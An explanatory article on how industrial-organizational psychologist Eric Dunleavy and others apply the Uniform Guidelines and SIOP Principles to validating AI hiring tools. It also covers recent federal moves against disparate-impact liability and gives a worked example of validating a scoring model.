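# Eric Dunleavy on validating AI hiring assessments under the Uniform Guidelines and the SIOP Principles

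## Who Eric Dunleavy is and what he has said about AI in hiring

Eric Dunleavy is an American industrial-organizational psychologist who analyses hiring tests for employers and serves as an expert in employment lawsuits. Psychologists in his field study work, including whether a test predicts how well applicants will do a job. They use the term "selection procedure" for any test, score, interview or other tool that informs a decision such as hiring or promotion. Dunleavy has cautiously said that AI hiring tools look like selection procedures too, and that the questions employers have long faced about ordinary tests also apply to these tools.

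Most of those questions come from two documents. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, adopted the Uniform Guidelines with other agencies in 1978. They cover how employers should check selection procedures for unequal effects on different groups, and how to validate those procedures by gathering evidence that they are related to the job. The SIOP Principles are the profession's own standards for validation, issued by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). The two documents overlap but are not identical, and Dunleavy has worked with both for most of his career.

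Dunleavy earned his doctorate at the University of Houston in 2004 and co-wrote a column on employment law for SIOP's professional magazine for seven years, according to the EEOC's hearing biography, *Eric M. Dunleavy, PhD* (2016). In 2007 he joined DCI Consulting, which advises employers on hiring, pay and compliance with discrimination law. He is now its Vice President of Employment & Litigation Services and leads a group of psychologists and labor economists. DCI Consulting's profile, *Eric Dunleavy, Ph.D*, describes his most recent work as research on bias audits, which check the results of hiring tools, including AI-based assessments, for differences between groups. He also belonged to a SIOP task force that discussed AI-based assessments with the EEOC and the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors.

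Dunleavy and Scott B. Morris edited *Adverse Impact Analysis* (2017), a book on the data and statistics that specialists use to detect unequal hiring outcomes. Dunleavy also sat on the committee of eleven psychologists, co-chaired by Paul Sackett and Nancy Tippins, that produced the fifth edition of SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). The American Psychological Association approved that edition as its own policy. Because a committee wrote it, any one sentence is weak evidence of what Dunleavy personally thinks.

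The same caution applies to his work on AI for the Institute for Workplace Equality, a nonprofit employer association where he is also on the faculty. In 2022 he was a member of its technical advisory committee on AI in employment decisions, which the institute says had 40 experts. Victoria Lipnic, a former EEOC chair, led the committee. According to a summary on JD Supra, its members included data scientists, psychologists, tool vendors, former officials, and attorneys for both employers and workers. The committee's report covered five subjects, including how far the Uniform Guidelines apply to AI tools. SHRM reported that the committee recommended, among other things, that employers tell applicants when they use AI to assess them and obtain consent first. The recommendations came from the committee as a whole, so outsiders can't tell which ones Dunleavy pressed for.

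### The three questions

Dunleavy's approach to AI tools follows the structure of disparate impact, the legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful without proof of intent to discriminate. For example, an employer may require every applicant to pass the same strength test. If women pass at a much lower rate than men, the test has adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another. Adverse impact prompts further inquiry but does not by itself establish that the test is unlawful.

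HR-Guide's *EEO* describes a three-step inquiry for lawsuits under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in which the burden of proof shifts between the parties.

1. **Impact.** The plaintiff must prove, usually with statistics, that a particular practice has a substantial adverse impact on a protected group. The employer can attack the analysis or offer different figures.
2. **Job-relatedness.** If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The words are the statute's, as quoted by Waxman, Lee and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, a government filing in a dispute over a transit authority's cutoff score.
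3. **Alternatives.** Even then the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer had a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another procedure that serves the employer's purpose with less adverse impact.

The Uniform Guidelines follow the same steps but give the employer more to do at the last one. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an employer that carries out a validity study should look into suitable alternatives as part of it. The employer should therefore already have searched for the kind of alternative that a plaintiff would later have to prove exists. The Guidelines also treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets the terms of another section. Their legal standing is now in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in June 2026, as Knappenberger (2026) reported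 in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The Guidelines include a rule of thumb for identifying adverse impact, called the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. Federal agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of the men who apply and 42% of the women, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, so the hiring process fails the rule.

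The rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and chance could explain the difference. In the example, if 50 men and 50 women applied, 30 men and 21 women would be hired, a difference that narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With 500 of each, the same hiring rates would produce a clearly significant difference. Much of the technical work in Dunleavy's specialty deals with cases where the ratio and the significance test lead to different conclusions.

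### The 2016 testimony

Dunleavy made his fullest public statement on AI in hiring on 13 October 2016, at an EEOC public meeting on big data in the workplace. He testified on behalf of the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a professional association. He spoke of "big data tools" and seldom mentioned AI, but he meant tools that combined large, changing datasets with machine learning. His examples resemble products that vendors sell today. They included automated résumé review, data from social media, video games that measure an applicant's traits, and software that analyses recorded interviews for what applicants say, how they say it and how they look while saying it.

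Dunleavy (2016), in *Written Testimony of Eric M. Dunleavy, PhD*, began by pointing out that employers had been trying for decades to predict performance, absence and turnover from what they knew about applicants. Psychologists had a long literature on "biodata", the use of work and life history for this purpose. The data and statistical methods had changed a good deal, but what employers wanted to predict had changed much less.

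His argument depends on big data tools counting as selection procedures, which some people had questioned. He cited the SIOP Principles of 2003, which define a selection procedure as an assessment instrument that informs a personnel decision, and noted that the definition in the Uniform Guidelines was broader but generally consistent. Both definitions depend on how the employer uses a tool, not on the mathematics inside it. He concluded that if employers use big data tools for high-stakes decisions, the tools "would seem to be no different than traditional selection procedures in this way". A program that ranks applicants clearly meets that condition. A program that only decides who sees a job advertisement is a harder case. He mentioned online recruiting elsewhere in the testimony but did not say how the definition would apply to it.

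Dunleavy told the commission that big data tools "seem to fit" with traditional Title VII scenarios and with what he called a "Uniform Guidelines style" approach to scrutiny. If the tools are selection procedures, three questions follow. The first "may be" whether the tool has substantial adverse impact. If it does, the second concerns job-relatedness and business necessity, where traditional concepts of validation "may apply". The third may be whether the employer could have used another tool that was just as valid and had less adverse impact. Dunleavy hedged throughout, which was reasonable given that he had just told the commission there was little legal precedent. He also listed features of the new tools, such as algorithms that keep changing, that could make the old methods awkward to carry out.

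He dealt with intentional discrimination separately and more briefly. The concern there is whether the algorithm directly uses race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. If it does not, and the tool's designers did not consider that characteristic either, intentional discrimination "may not be an issue of concern". This leaves out proxies, which are inputs such as a postal code that can stand in for race without naming it. His written testimony does not use the word, but two of his DCI colleagues, Holland and Haimann, raised proxies in *EEOC Hearing on Big Data*, their account of his appearance, as an example of the questions still to be thought through. Under his scheme, a proxy that nobody chose for its link to race would come up under the first of the three questions, as adverse impact. Holland and Haimann also raised their own question of whether an employer could ever defend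 a black-box model, one whose inputs and their combination nobody can readily inspect or explain.

Dunleavy argued that people remain part of the decision even when it is automated. He granted that computer scoring might leave a hiring manager less room for deliberate bias, but people still choose the initial inputs, the work outcome to predict and the method of prediction. They also decide whether to look at adverse impact and for which groups. These choices are made early, and applicants never see them. The designer of an ordinary test makes much the same choices, which supports his case for treating AI assessments and ordinary tests alike.

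Dunleavy had seen "little empirical research" on the validity and adverse impact of big data tools in employee selection. He thought such research was likely feasible in some cases, given how much data the tools use. He cited a SHRM survey of 279 members, in which 32% said their organizations used big data in human resources. Of those, 23% analysed data with a specific research question in mind, 9% mined it without one, and the rest did both. An employer that finds a pattern without looking for anything in particular may have a hard time explaining afterwards what its tool measures. Dunleavy advised considering what a tool measures, along with its purpose, the research behind it and any differences between groups.

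He ended by saying that employers could use big data to make employment decisions, since some already did. Whether they should, and how to go about it in their own situation, were "separate questions". Some employers he worked with had considered the issues, validated a tool and used it, while others had considered the same issues and decided against it. He gave no names or numbers, so the remark shows that an employer can carry out this kind of review but not how often the tool is then adopted.

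Dunleavy also told the commission that he had "no vested interest" in whether employers use big data tools. Taken literally, that is plausible, since DCI can advise a client to adopt a tool or to drop it. But on its sales page, *Bias Audits of Automated Employment Decision Tools*, DCI Consulting offers independent audits and expert reviews of traditional and AI-based assessments, measured against standards such as the Uniform Guidelines, and tells employers that the work can save them money and protect their reputation. The firm therefore has an interest in the scrutiny of AI tools, because it has more to sell if regulators and courts hold them to those standards. That is more of a reason for care with his judgments about how much testing is enough than with his reading of the definitions, which anyone can check against the two texts.

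### Slides from 2023, and a case that did not test them

Seven years later Dunleavy applied the same scheme explicitly to AI. Slides he presented with Nancy Holt in September 2023 show the three questions as a flowchart for AI tools, starting with adverse impact, then job-relatedness, then alternatives. The slides also include a warning that vendors' claims about their products are easier to make than to demonstrate. This resembles his 2016 complaint about missing research, but is directed at vendors. The warning matters most for job-relatedness, because the employer has to prove it in court and can't do so with a vendor's marketing material. Dunleavy returned to the subject in February 2024 in a session with his colleague Dave Schmidt. In the abstract, DCI Consulting (2024) noted that employers have historically been legally responsible for the assessments they use, and predicted that vendor-built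 AI tools would make responsibility and liability more complex.

In the same month as the slides, the EEOC announced a settlement that might look like a first test of the framework. iTutorGroup, three linked companies that sold online English lessons to students in China, hired tutors in the United States. According to EEOC (2023), the companies programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants. HR Dive, citing the agency's complaint, reported that one applicant gave her real birth date and was rejected immediately. She applied again about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and agreed to pay $365,000.

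The case involved hiring software, but it raised none of the three questions. The EEOC alleged that people had written an age limit into a program, which is intentional discrimination. That fits the other category in Dunleavy's testimony, in which a protected characteristic goes directly into the algorithm. The rule could be found without comparing selection rates, and nobody argued that age predicted good teaching. The agency's announcement does not mention AI. The Uniform Guidelines would not have governed the claim, because they do not apply to duties under the federal age discrimination statute. The case also settled, so it left no ruling for later cases to follow. A real test of the three questions would need a tool that is not given age, race or sex but still selects one group at a much lower rate.

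Little from Dunleavy himself is public after that. In September 2025 he was one of four presenters of a webinar on AI rules for employers, along with David Cohen of DCI and two attorneys from the law firm FortneyScott. The abstract from DCI Consulting (2025) lists new laws in California, Colorado and Texas, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and an executive order on AI, and the European Union's AI Act as subjects, but it doesn't include Dunleavy's opinion on any of them. He appears to have made no substantial public statement on AI hiring tools in 2026. The 2016 testimony remains the main source for his own reasoning at any length, and it is older than most of the tools now on sale.

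## Deciding which standards an AI tool must meet

Dunleavy argues that the three questions apply to AI tools because the standards cover those tools. He reasons that the standards define a selection procedure by its use, and that employers use AI tools to make employment decisions.

AI hiring assessments count as selection procedures under both the Uniform Guidelines and SIOP's usage. The Guidelines, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations, define a selection procedure as any measure or procedure "used as a basis for any employment decision". The definition covers everything from written tests to casual interviews and unscored application forms. SIOP uses the term just as broadly. Nancy Tippins, who co-chaired the committee that wrote the 2018 Principles, represented the society at an EEOC hearing in January 2023. In *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, she counted games, recorded interviews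 and algorithms that draw on résumés or social media as selection procedures.

The second premise is a question of fact that depends on how the employer uses the tool's output. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 50 résumés that a program ranks highest. The program is a selection procedure under both documents because its ranking eliminates the other 950 applicants, even if a person makes the final choice among the 50. The employer has a stronger argument that a person makes the decision if the recruiter reads every résumé and only glances at the ranking. But the ranking still informs the decision, much as an informal interview does, and the Guidelines cover informal interviews.

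A chatbot that only schedules interviews for people the employer has already chosen makes no selection decisions, so neither the Uniform Guidelines nor the SIOP Principles cover it. A small change in its settings can bring it under both. For example, it might ask applicants whether they can work nights and reject those who can't by ending the conversation. The employer may not notice the change because the vendor still sells the product as a scheduling tool.

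The Guidelines are hard to apply to tools that target job advertisements, because Section 2C excludes recruitment practices from the definition of a selection procedure. A program that shows a warehouse job mostly to men could shape the workforce more than any later test, yet it would fall outside that definition. The usual comparison of selection rates would miss its effect too, since those rates count only people who applied. The exclusion comes in a passage about outreach to groups that employers had previously shut out, so its drafters were probably not thinking of software that narrows an audience, but the wording is plain. A plaintiff would do better to rely on Title VII itself, which refers to a "particular employment practice", a wider term than "selection procedure". A tool that searches online profiles and invites a few people to apply is closer to a selection procedure, especially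 if the employer considers nobody else.

Once an employer knows which standards cover its AI tool, it knows which questions to answer, but it may not be able to answer them with existing methods. Tippins made the same distinction, saying that the Principles should apply to all tests used for employment decisions and that the challenge was working out how to apply them to AI.

### How the Guidelines and the Principles differ

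Tippins told the EEOC that much of the Principles is in line with the Guidelines, but that in several areas the Principles go further.

| | Uniform Guidelines (1978) | SIOP's position, as Tippins described it |
|---|---|---|
| When to validate | In most situations where a procedure has adverse impact | Whether or not there is adverse impact |
| Job analysis | Needed to find relevant measures of work behavior or performance | Also needed to decide which skills and abilities to measure |
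| Validity | Three approaches: criterion-related, content and construct | One concept, with several sources of evidence |
| Fairness | Studies of fairness where technically feasible | Several distinct meanings, with equal outcomes rejected as a definition |
| Documentation | A detailed list of required information | The same list, plus how the developer chose and built the algorithm |

The difference over when to validate has the largest practical effect. A résumé ranker that assigned scores at random would, over enough applicants, select every group at about the same rate. It would have no adverse impact, so the Guidelines would not require a validity study. The study that SIOP expects would show that the tool was useless. An employer that thinks only about legal exposure could therefore buy a tool that passes a bias audit but does not predict job performance. Dunleavy's three questions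 have the same gap, because the question about job-relatedness comes up only after someone finds adverse impact. Following his 2016 advice to look at what a tool measures and at the research behind it would reveal the problem.

The Principles, in turn, do not discuss adverse impact, although they encourage testing professionals to take the law into account. An employer could follow them fully and have a well-validated test, yet not know how many women it rejected. On measuring adverse impact, Tippins referred the commission to several statistical tests and cited the book that Dunleavy edited with Morris.

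The Principles are harder for AI developers to satisfy than the Guidelines on job analysis, the systematic study of a job's tasks and the abilities they require. Many AI tools learn from examples of past employees, using a criterion such as rated performance or turnover. The Guidelines call for a job analysis to show that the criterion is sensible. Under the Principles, the analysis should in most cases also identify what the test ought to measure, and a correlation between scores and performance is not enough by itself to show that a test is relevant to the job. Tippins acknowledged that this standard is difficult to meet for tools that use hundreds or even thousands of inputs, none of them designed to measure a particular skill. The job analysis may be less rigorous when the criterion is something every employer cares about, such as absenteeism.

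The change from three kinds of validity to one affects what a vendor can claim. Under the Principles, the evidence has to support the employer's specific interpretation of a score. Tippins gave the example of an algorithm that sorts applicants by whether they resemble a group of "good" employees. Without further evidence, the employer should not read its scores as predictions of job performance. The current employees may have been hired because they resembled one another, in which case the algorithm would have learned only the employer's hiring habits.

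SIOP also distinguishes several meanings of "fairness." Unequal pass rates should lead the employer to look for the cause, but SIOP does not define a fair test as one with equal pass rates. Applicants should have comparable testing conditions, which is a concern when one person takes a timed game on a fast laptop and another takes it on an old phone. They should also be able to show the relevant ability without an unrelated trait getting in the way. For example, a video interview that scores facial features should not put an applicant with a disability at a disadvantage unless the employer can show that those features are related to the job. Scores should also be free of systematic error that affects one group more than another. On an ordinary questionnaire, a reviewer can spot a question that could put women at a disadvantage, such as one about leading a sports team, but reviewing hundreds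 of algorithmic inputs in the same way may not be feasible.

In 2022 SIOP condensed its expectations for AI-based assessments into five requirements. Their content and scoring should be clearly related to the job. Their scores should be fair and unbiased, consistent if the applicant retakes the assessment, and accurate in predicting performance or another relevant outcome. Developers should document every step for later auditing. None of Dunleavy's three questions covers consistency, which is hard to achieve with a language model that may score the same résumé differently on two occasions. In January 2023 SIOP followed with longer recommendations on validating and using such assessments. Tippins said they explain how the profession's requirements for employment tests apply to AI. The recommendations state SIOP's position, which is not necessarily Dunleavy's.

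### Whether the Guidelines are out of date

One objection to the Guidelines, which date from 1978, is that the science has moved on. The psychologists Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks made this case in *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection* (2011). One of their main complaints was that the Guidelines reflect an older belief that a test which works for one employer may not work for the next, so each may need a local study. Later research pooled the results of many studies and found that the validity of established tests carries over between settings much better than psychologists had assumed.

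One reply to this objection is that Section 5 of the Guidelines allows for new validation strategies as the psychological profession accepts them, and that the drafters meant the validation rules to be consistent with professional standards. An employer can therefore use modern methods without waiting for an amendment. The objection is also weaker for AI tools than for the tests that McDaniel and his colleagues had in mind. Psychologists have studied reasoning tests for generations, so pooled research supports a familiar one. A vendor's new algorithm has no comparable record, and evidence from one client may be of little use for the next if the model has changed in between.

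In *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (2019), the lawyers Matthew Scherer, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich questioned how well rules made for conventional tests suit algorithms that learn from large datasets. Tippins wanted the existing standards to apply, but in her testimony she described several difficulties in applying them. Some platforms can update an algorithm whenever new data arrive, so two applicants for the same job may receive scores from different versions, each of which needs its own evidence of validity. Developers also tend to report prediction error where psychologists report correlations, which makes it hard to compare the validity of two tools.

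These are good reasons to write better technical guidance, but not to exempt AI tools from scrutiny. An employer can freeze a model while hiring for a position, and Tippins noted that researchers can check an algorithm's scores against job performance with ordinary correlations. If a tool changes so often that nobody can validate it, the employer can choose another one. The law firm NT Lakis went further in *Uniform Guidelines Are as Relevant as Ever*, where it took the spread of AI as a reason to keep the Guidelines.

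### The federal changes of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has attacked the Guidelines on other grounds. On April 23, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI*, 2025). According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the order directed all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. It also directed the Justice Department and the EEOC chair to review pending cases that relied on the theory, and the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use it.

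The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave the legal reasoning on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, written at the request of EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas. Its central argument was that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cited *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The office concluded that, to avoid that outcome, Title VII should reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. This reading would make each of the three questions harder for a plaintiff.

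In a disparate-impact claim, the plaintiff would have to identify the specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity. That is a heavy burden for an applicant who has passed through an advertising tool, a résumé ranker and a scored video interview without seeing how any of them works. Under a Title VII provision that the opinion does not discuss, a plaintiff who shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis may challenge the process as a whole. This provision could be important in a case involving a black-box model.

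The change to job-relatedness is larger. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and an employer would lose only if its practice had no plausible connection to the job. The office's examples include aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements, but no AI tools. The presumption is hard to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established disparate impact. In that case the Supreme Court disallowed a high-school requirement and a general intelligence test because neither was significantly related to job performance. The office replied that the facts of *Griggs* carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, although the lower courts had found no such discrimination. If judges accept the presumption, a vendor's plausible account of its algorithm might be enough where the Guidelines call for a study.

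A plaintiff who proposed an alternative procedure would need to prove that it was equally effective, including in its cost, and had less impact. A reasonable dispute about either cost or effectiveness would favor the employer. The office inserted the words "equally effective" in brackets when its opinion quoted Title VII. It took them from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, which was quoting an earlier opinion. But a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly point out that Title VII ties the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the court decided *Wards Cove*.

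The office also criticized the validation rules directly in its opinion. By its count, an employer must document 34 essential items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It called this burden excessive and noted that employers often can't tell whether a procedure has adverse impact until they have analysed it by group. The complaint is somewhat convincing for a small firm that writes its own interview questions, but less so for AI. The required items include a full description of the work outcomes and the averages and spread of the scores, and a company that has trained a model on such data should already have most of this.

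Federal agencies have begun to act on these views. The EEOC is to stop investigations based on disparate impact under an enforcement plan adopted in June 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, denounced the plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". In July the OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors has proposed to rescind its copy of the Guidelines, Littler reported.

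According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of its copy of the Guidelines, including the validation framework, through a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The agency would address the record-keeping requirements in a separate proposal with public comment. The White House had received the rescission plan for review by October, but there was no public report of a final rule by early December. Until the EEOC publishes one, its copy of the Guidelines remains in the federal code.

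### What binds an employer now

None of this has changed Title VII. Congress wrote the three-step inquiry into the statute in 1991, and neither a president nor an agency can remove it. The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as Crowell & Moring told clients in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), three days after the opinion's release. The firm also expects challenges to disparate-impact theory based on the department's arguments, so judges will have to decide how much of the opinion to accept. The opinion does not address age discrimination claims, which arise under another statute, so its reasoning does not cover an older applicant's challenge to a résumé ranker.

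Private plaintiffs and states have therefore become more important as the EEOC withdraws. The attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, maintained in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, that disparate-impact protections remain legal and enforceable. Some state and local rules on automated hiring go beyond federal law, and an employer that hires nationally has to meet those as well. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the federal statute's test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, applies equally to a machine that scores résumés.

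Rescinding the Guidelines could make it harder for employers to defend their AI tools in court. Ogletree Deakins pointed out that the statute provides the employer's defense, but the Guidelines supplied an accepted method of proving it. Without them, an employer sued over an AI tool would still have to show that the tool is job-related, with less certainty about what evidence a court will accept. Judges may keep using the Guidelines' validation principles in practice, so the firm advised employers to keep their validation records.

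No statute requires employers to follow the SIOP Principles. The Principles get their authority from the profession, so a change in federal policy does not affect them. They influence employers mainly through the psychologists employers hire and the experts who testify for or against those employers. A psychologist who follows the Principles would want evidence that an AI tool predicts something about the job even if the tool had no adverse impact and nobody was likely to sue.

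## Showing that a model's scores are job-related

Employers usually show that an AI tool is job-related with a criterion-related study, which tests whether people with higher scores do better on a criterion such as performance ratings. Content and construct studies suit these tools less well. A content study compares what a test contains with what the job involves, but Tippins told the EEOC that many algorithms have too many variables for experts to judge each one. Section 14C(1) of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) also rules out content studies for traits such as personality, judgment and leadership. A construct study is meant to show that a test measures a trait the job requires, but under Section 14D it normally needs criterion-related evidence too.

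A hypothetical company with 1,000 call center agents wants a model that scores applicants' written answers to questions about difficult customers. The model will learn from current agents' written answers and their supervisors' ratings.

### Choosing the criterion and the sample

The company starts with a job analysis, which Section 14A generally requires. Under Section 14B(2), the analysis should identify measures of important duties or outcomes. If agents mostly resolve complaints and rarely sell anything, a rating of sales ability is a poor criterion, however well the model predicts it. Section 14B(3) lets an employer skip the full analysis for production rate, error rate, tardiness, absenteeism and length of service if it can show they matter to the business. These measures look more objective than ratings, but a high production rate can include calls that an agent closed without solving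 the customer's problem.

The company then has to check the ratings. Section 14B(2) calls for careful instructions to raters and a search for anything that unfairly changes one group's results, especially when groups' ratings differ. Having two supervisors rate each agent separately would help. If they often disagree, the ratings are mostly noise and no model can predict them well. Section 14B(3) also requires safeguards to keep test scores from influencing the ratings. A company could easily break this rule by displaying an AI tool's scores on a dashboard that supervisors see. Some of the correlation between scores and ratings would then exist because the scores had influenced the supervisors.

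Section 14B(4) says the people in the study should, as far as feasible, resemble the candidates normally available for the job, including by race and sex. Tippins warned that an algorithm trained on a workforce unlike the applicants may work for only some of them. Testing current employees is quick, but agents with three years' experience may use product names and company phrases that no applicant would know. The slower design is to score applicants, hire without using the scores, and compare the scores with the hires' performance a year later.

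Applicants may also get a chatbot to write their answers, which employees in a study have less reason to do. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, called this a critical vulnerability of unsupervised assessments. In his experience, candidates who used AI-generated answers for highly skilled jobs were weaker and did not score well enough to be hired. He thought such answers might be good enough for low-skill jobs, where they could hide poor language skills. A call center should therefore be cautious about a study that uses only answers its employees wrote themselves.

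### Testing the model on people it has not seen

Developers fit a model to one set of people, the training set, then check its predictions on another, the test set. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, gave a random 20% of the data as an example of a test set. The hypothetical company trains its model on 800 agents and tests it on the other 200.

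Suppose the correlation between scores and rated performance is 0.45 in the training data and 0.25 among the 200 held-out agents. Squaring these correlations shows that scores account for about 20% of the variation in ratings in the training data, but about 6% among the held-out agents. The drop occurs because the model has partly learned chance patterns in the training data, such as a phrase that two highly rated agents happened to use. Section 14B(7) warns against techniques that inflate validity in this way and names cross-validation, meaning a test on new people, as one safeguard. The safeguard fails if the developers try thirty models on the same 200 agents and report the best one, and they would then need to test that model on another group of agents.

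The company next asks whether chance could explain the 0.25. Section 14B(5) generally requires significance at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong no more than one time in twenty. With *r* as the correlation and *n* as the number of people, the test is:

t = r√((n−2)/(1−r²)) = 0.25 × √(198/0.9375) ≈ 3.6

The threshold for 200 people is about 2, so the model passes. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.38, so the model could be barely useful or fairly good. If the correlation is 0.25 and both scores and ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of agents in the top half on scores would also be in the top half on ratings, compared with 50% if scores were random.

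Statistical significance means much less in a very large sample. With 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.02 would pass the same test. Section 14B(6) sets no minimum correlation, but an employer that relies on a low correlation from a large study will face close review if the procedure has a large adverse impact. Under Section 5G, evidence strong enough to justify a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking applicants by score, if ranking has the greater adverse impact.

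The company might argue that 0.25 underestimates the correlation because of range restriction. It has ratings only for people it hired, whose scores probably vary less than applicants' scores do. This usually lowers a correlation, much as height would seem to matter less in basketball if you watched only professionals. If applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores, the standard correction raises 0.25 to about 0.36.

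That correction assumes that the company hired on the score itself, that the relationship is a straight line across the whole range, and that predictions are equally accurate at every score. The first assumption is false for a new model because the company chose its current agents by other means, so it needs a different formula. The second is doubtful for machine learning models, which developers often choose because they can fit curved relationships. The company can't check the last two assumptions directly because nobody has performance data for the rejected applicants. Section 15B(8) requires the company to explain any correction and show the uncorrected figure.

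### Comparing groups and keeping records

A model can predict well overall and still make systematic errors for one group, which psychologists call predictive bias. Tippins explained that they usually look for it by fitting a line between scores and performance for each group and comparing the lines' slopes and intercepts. If the slopes differ, the same increase in score goes with a larger increase in performance in one group than in the other. If the slopes match but the intercepts differ, people with the same score perform differently, on average, depending on their group. For example, a model that predicts a performance rating of 3.5 for everyone who scores 70 underestimates the women if women with that score average 3.7 and men average 3.4.

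Section 14B(8) generally calls for this kind of study when a procedure has adverse impact and the study is feasible, which it often isn't. If only 40 of the 200 held-out agents are Black, a correlation of 0.25 in that group gives a t of about 1.6, which is not significant, so the company would not know whether the model works for Black agents. According to the section, small employers usually can't do such studies, and the duty falls mainly on large employers and test developers. A vendor with many clients could combine data from similar jobs.

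Tippins noted that researchers have done little work on predictive bias in complex algorithms and that courts have hardly tested the methods. The comparison is still possible because even a complex model usually produces a single score, but it is harder to find out which inputs caused a difference.

The company also has to keep a record of the study. It should include a complete and explicit description of the procedure (Section 15B(7)) and any weights given to its parts (Section 15B(10)). For a neural network, a printed list of millions of weights would not be useful. Tippins's more useful standard is to provide enough documentation for someone else to reproduce the computations. In practice this means saving the model, its code and the data. The company should also keep records for each person in the study, without names, including the ratings each supervisor gave (Section 15B(11)).

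Under Section 7A of the Uniform Guidelines, an employer that buys a model remains responsible for evidence that its scores are job-related. Promotional literature, testimonials and the seller's credentials can't replace that evidence under Section 9A. Section 7B allows the employer to rely on the vendor's study if job analyses show that the job studied and the employer's own job involve substantially the same major work behaviors. The study should also have examined fairness for the groups in the employer's labor market, though the Guidelines make some allowance if the employer can't study fairness itself.

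### The complications Dunleavy named

Dunleavy listed four complications in 2016, each in a line or two, and did not say how to solve them. The first was "ambiguity of what is being measured". He said the range of inputs and the complexity of the algorithms may make it hard to tell which variables a tool considers and how it combines them.

At the same hearing, another psychologist, Kathleen Lundquist, gave the extreme example of an algorithm that could score more than 100,000 data points (Lundquist, 2016, *Written Testimony of Kathleen K. Lundquist, PhD*). The average candidate had data for only about 500 of them, and rarely the same 500 as the next candidate, so two applicants for one job were in effect taking different tests. A study could find a respectable average correlation even if the scores meant little for people with sparse records. Employers can reduce this problem by asking everyone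 the same questions and using only the answers in the model. They can also report validity separately for applicants with a lot of data and those with little.

The second complication Dunleavy raised was "constantly changing algorithms", which may make it hard to isolate a specific procedure over time. Lundquist said an employer must establish validity for each version it uses to make decisions.

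An employer that freezes a model while hiring should also record which version scored each applicant and test any update before using it. The employer can run the new model on agents whose data neither version was trained on, then repeat the checks on validity and group differences. These checks are needed even if the two versions' scores are highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.95 and the employer selects the top 50 of 1,000 applicants, about a quarter of the 50 would change, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Even a frozen model needs occasional review because jobs and applicants change, though Section 5K sets no fixed expiry date for a validity study.

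The third complication was ethics and security, including confidentiality and privacy. Validation needs detailed personal records, which privacy rules may require an employer to delete. For example, Campion noted that an Illinois law on AI video interviews requires employers to erase the recordings after a period. An employer can't rescore a deleted interview with a newer model, so it should plan any comparison of model versions before the deletion deadline.

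The fourth was inputs that may break a law on their face. Dunleavy mentioned the federal statutes on disability, family leave and credit reports, as well as state pay laws. A record of medical leave might predict attendance very well, but that would not make it lawful to use. Removing the input produces a new model, so the old model's validity figure no longer applies. It is much cheaper to review the inputs before the study than after it.

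### Whether a stable correlation is enough

Even if the company does all this and the correlation holds up year after year, Tippins thinks it should also understand what the model measures and how the scores relate to the skills and abilities that the job's tasks require.

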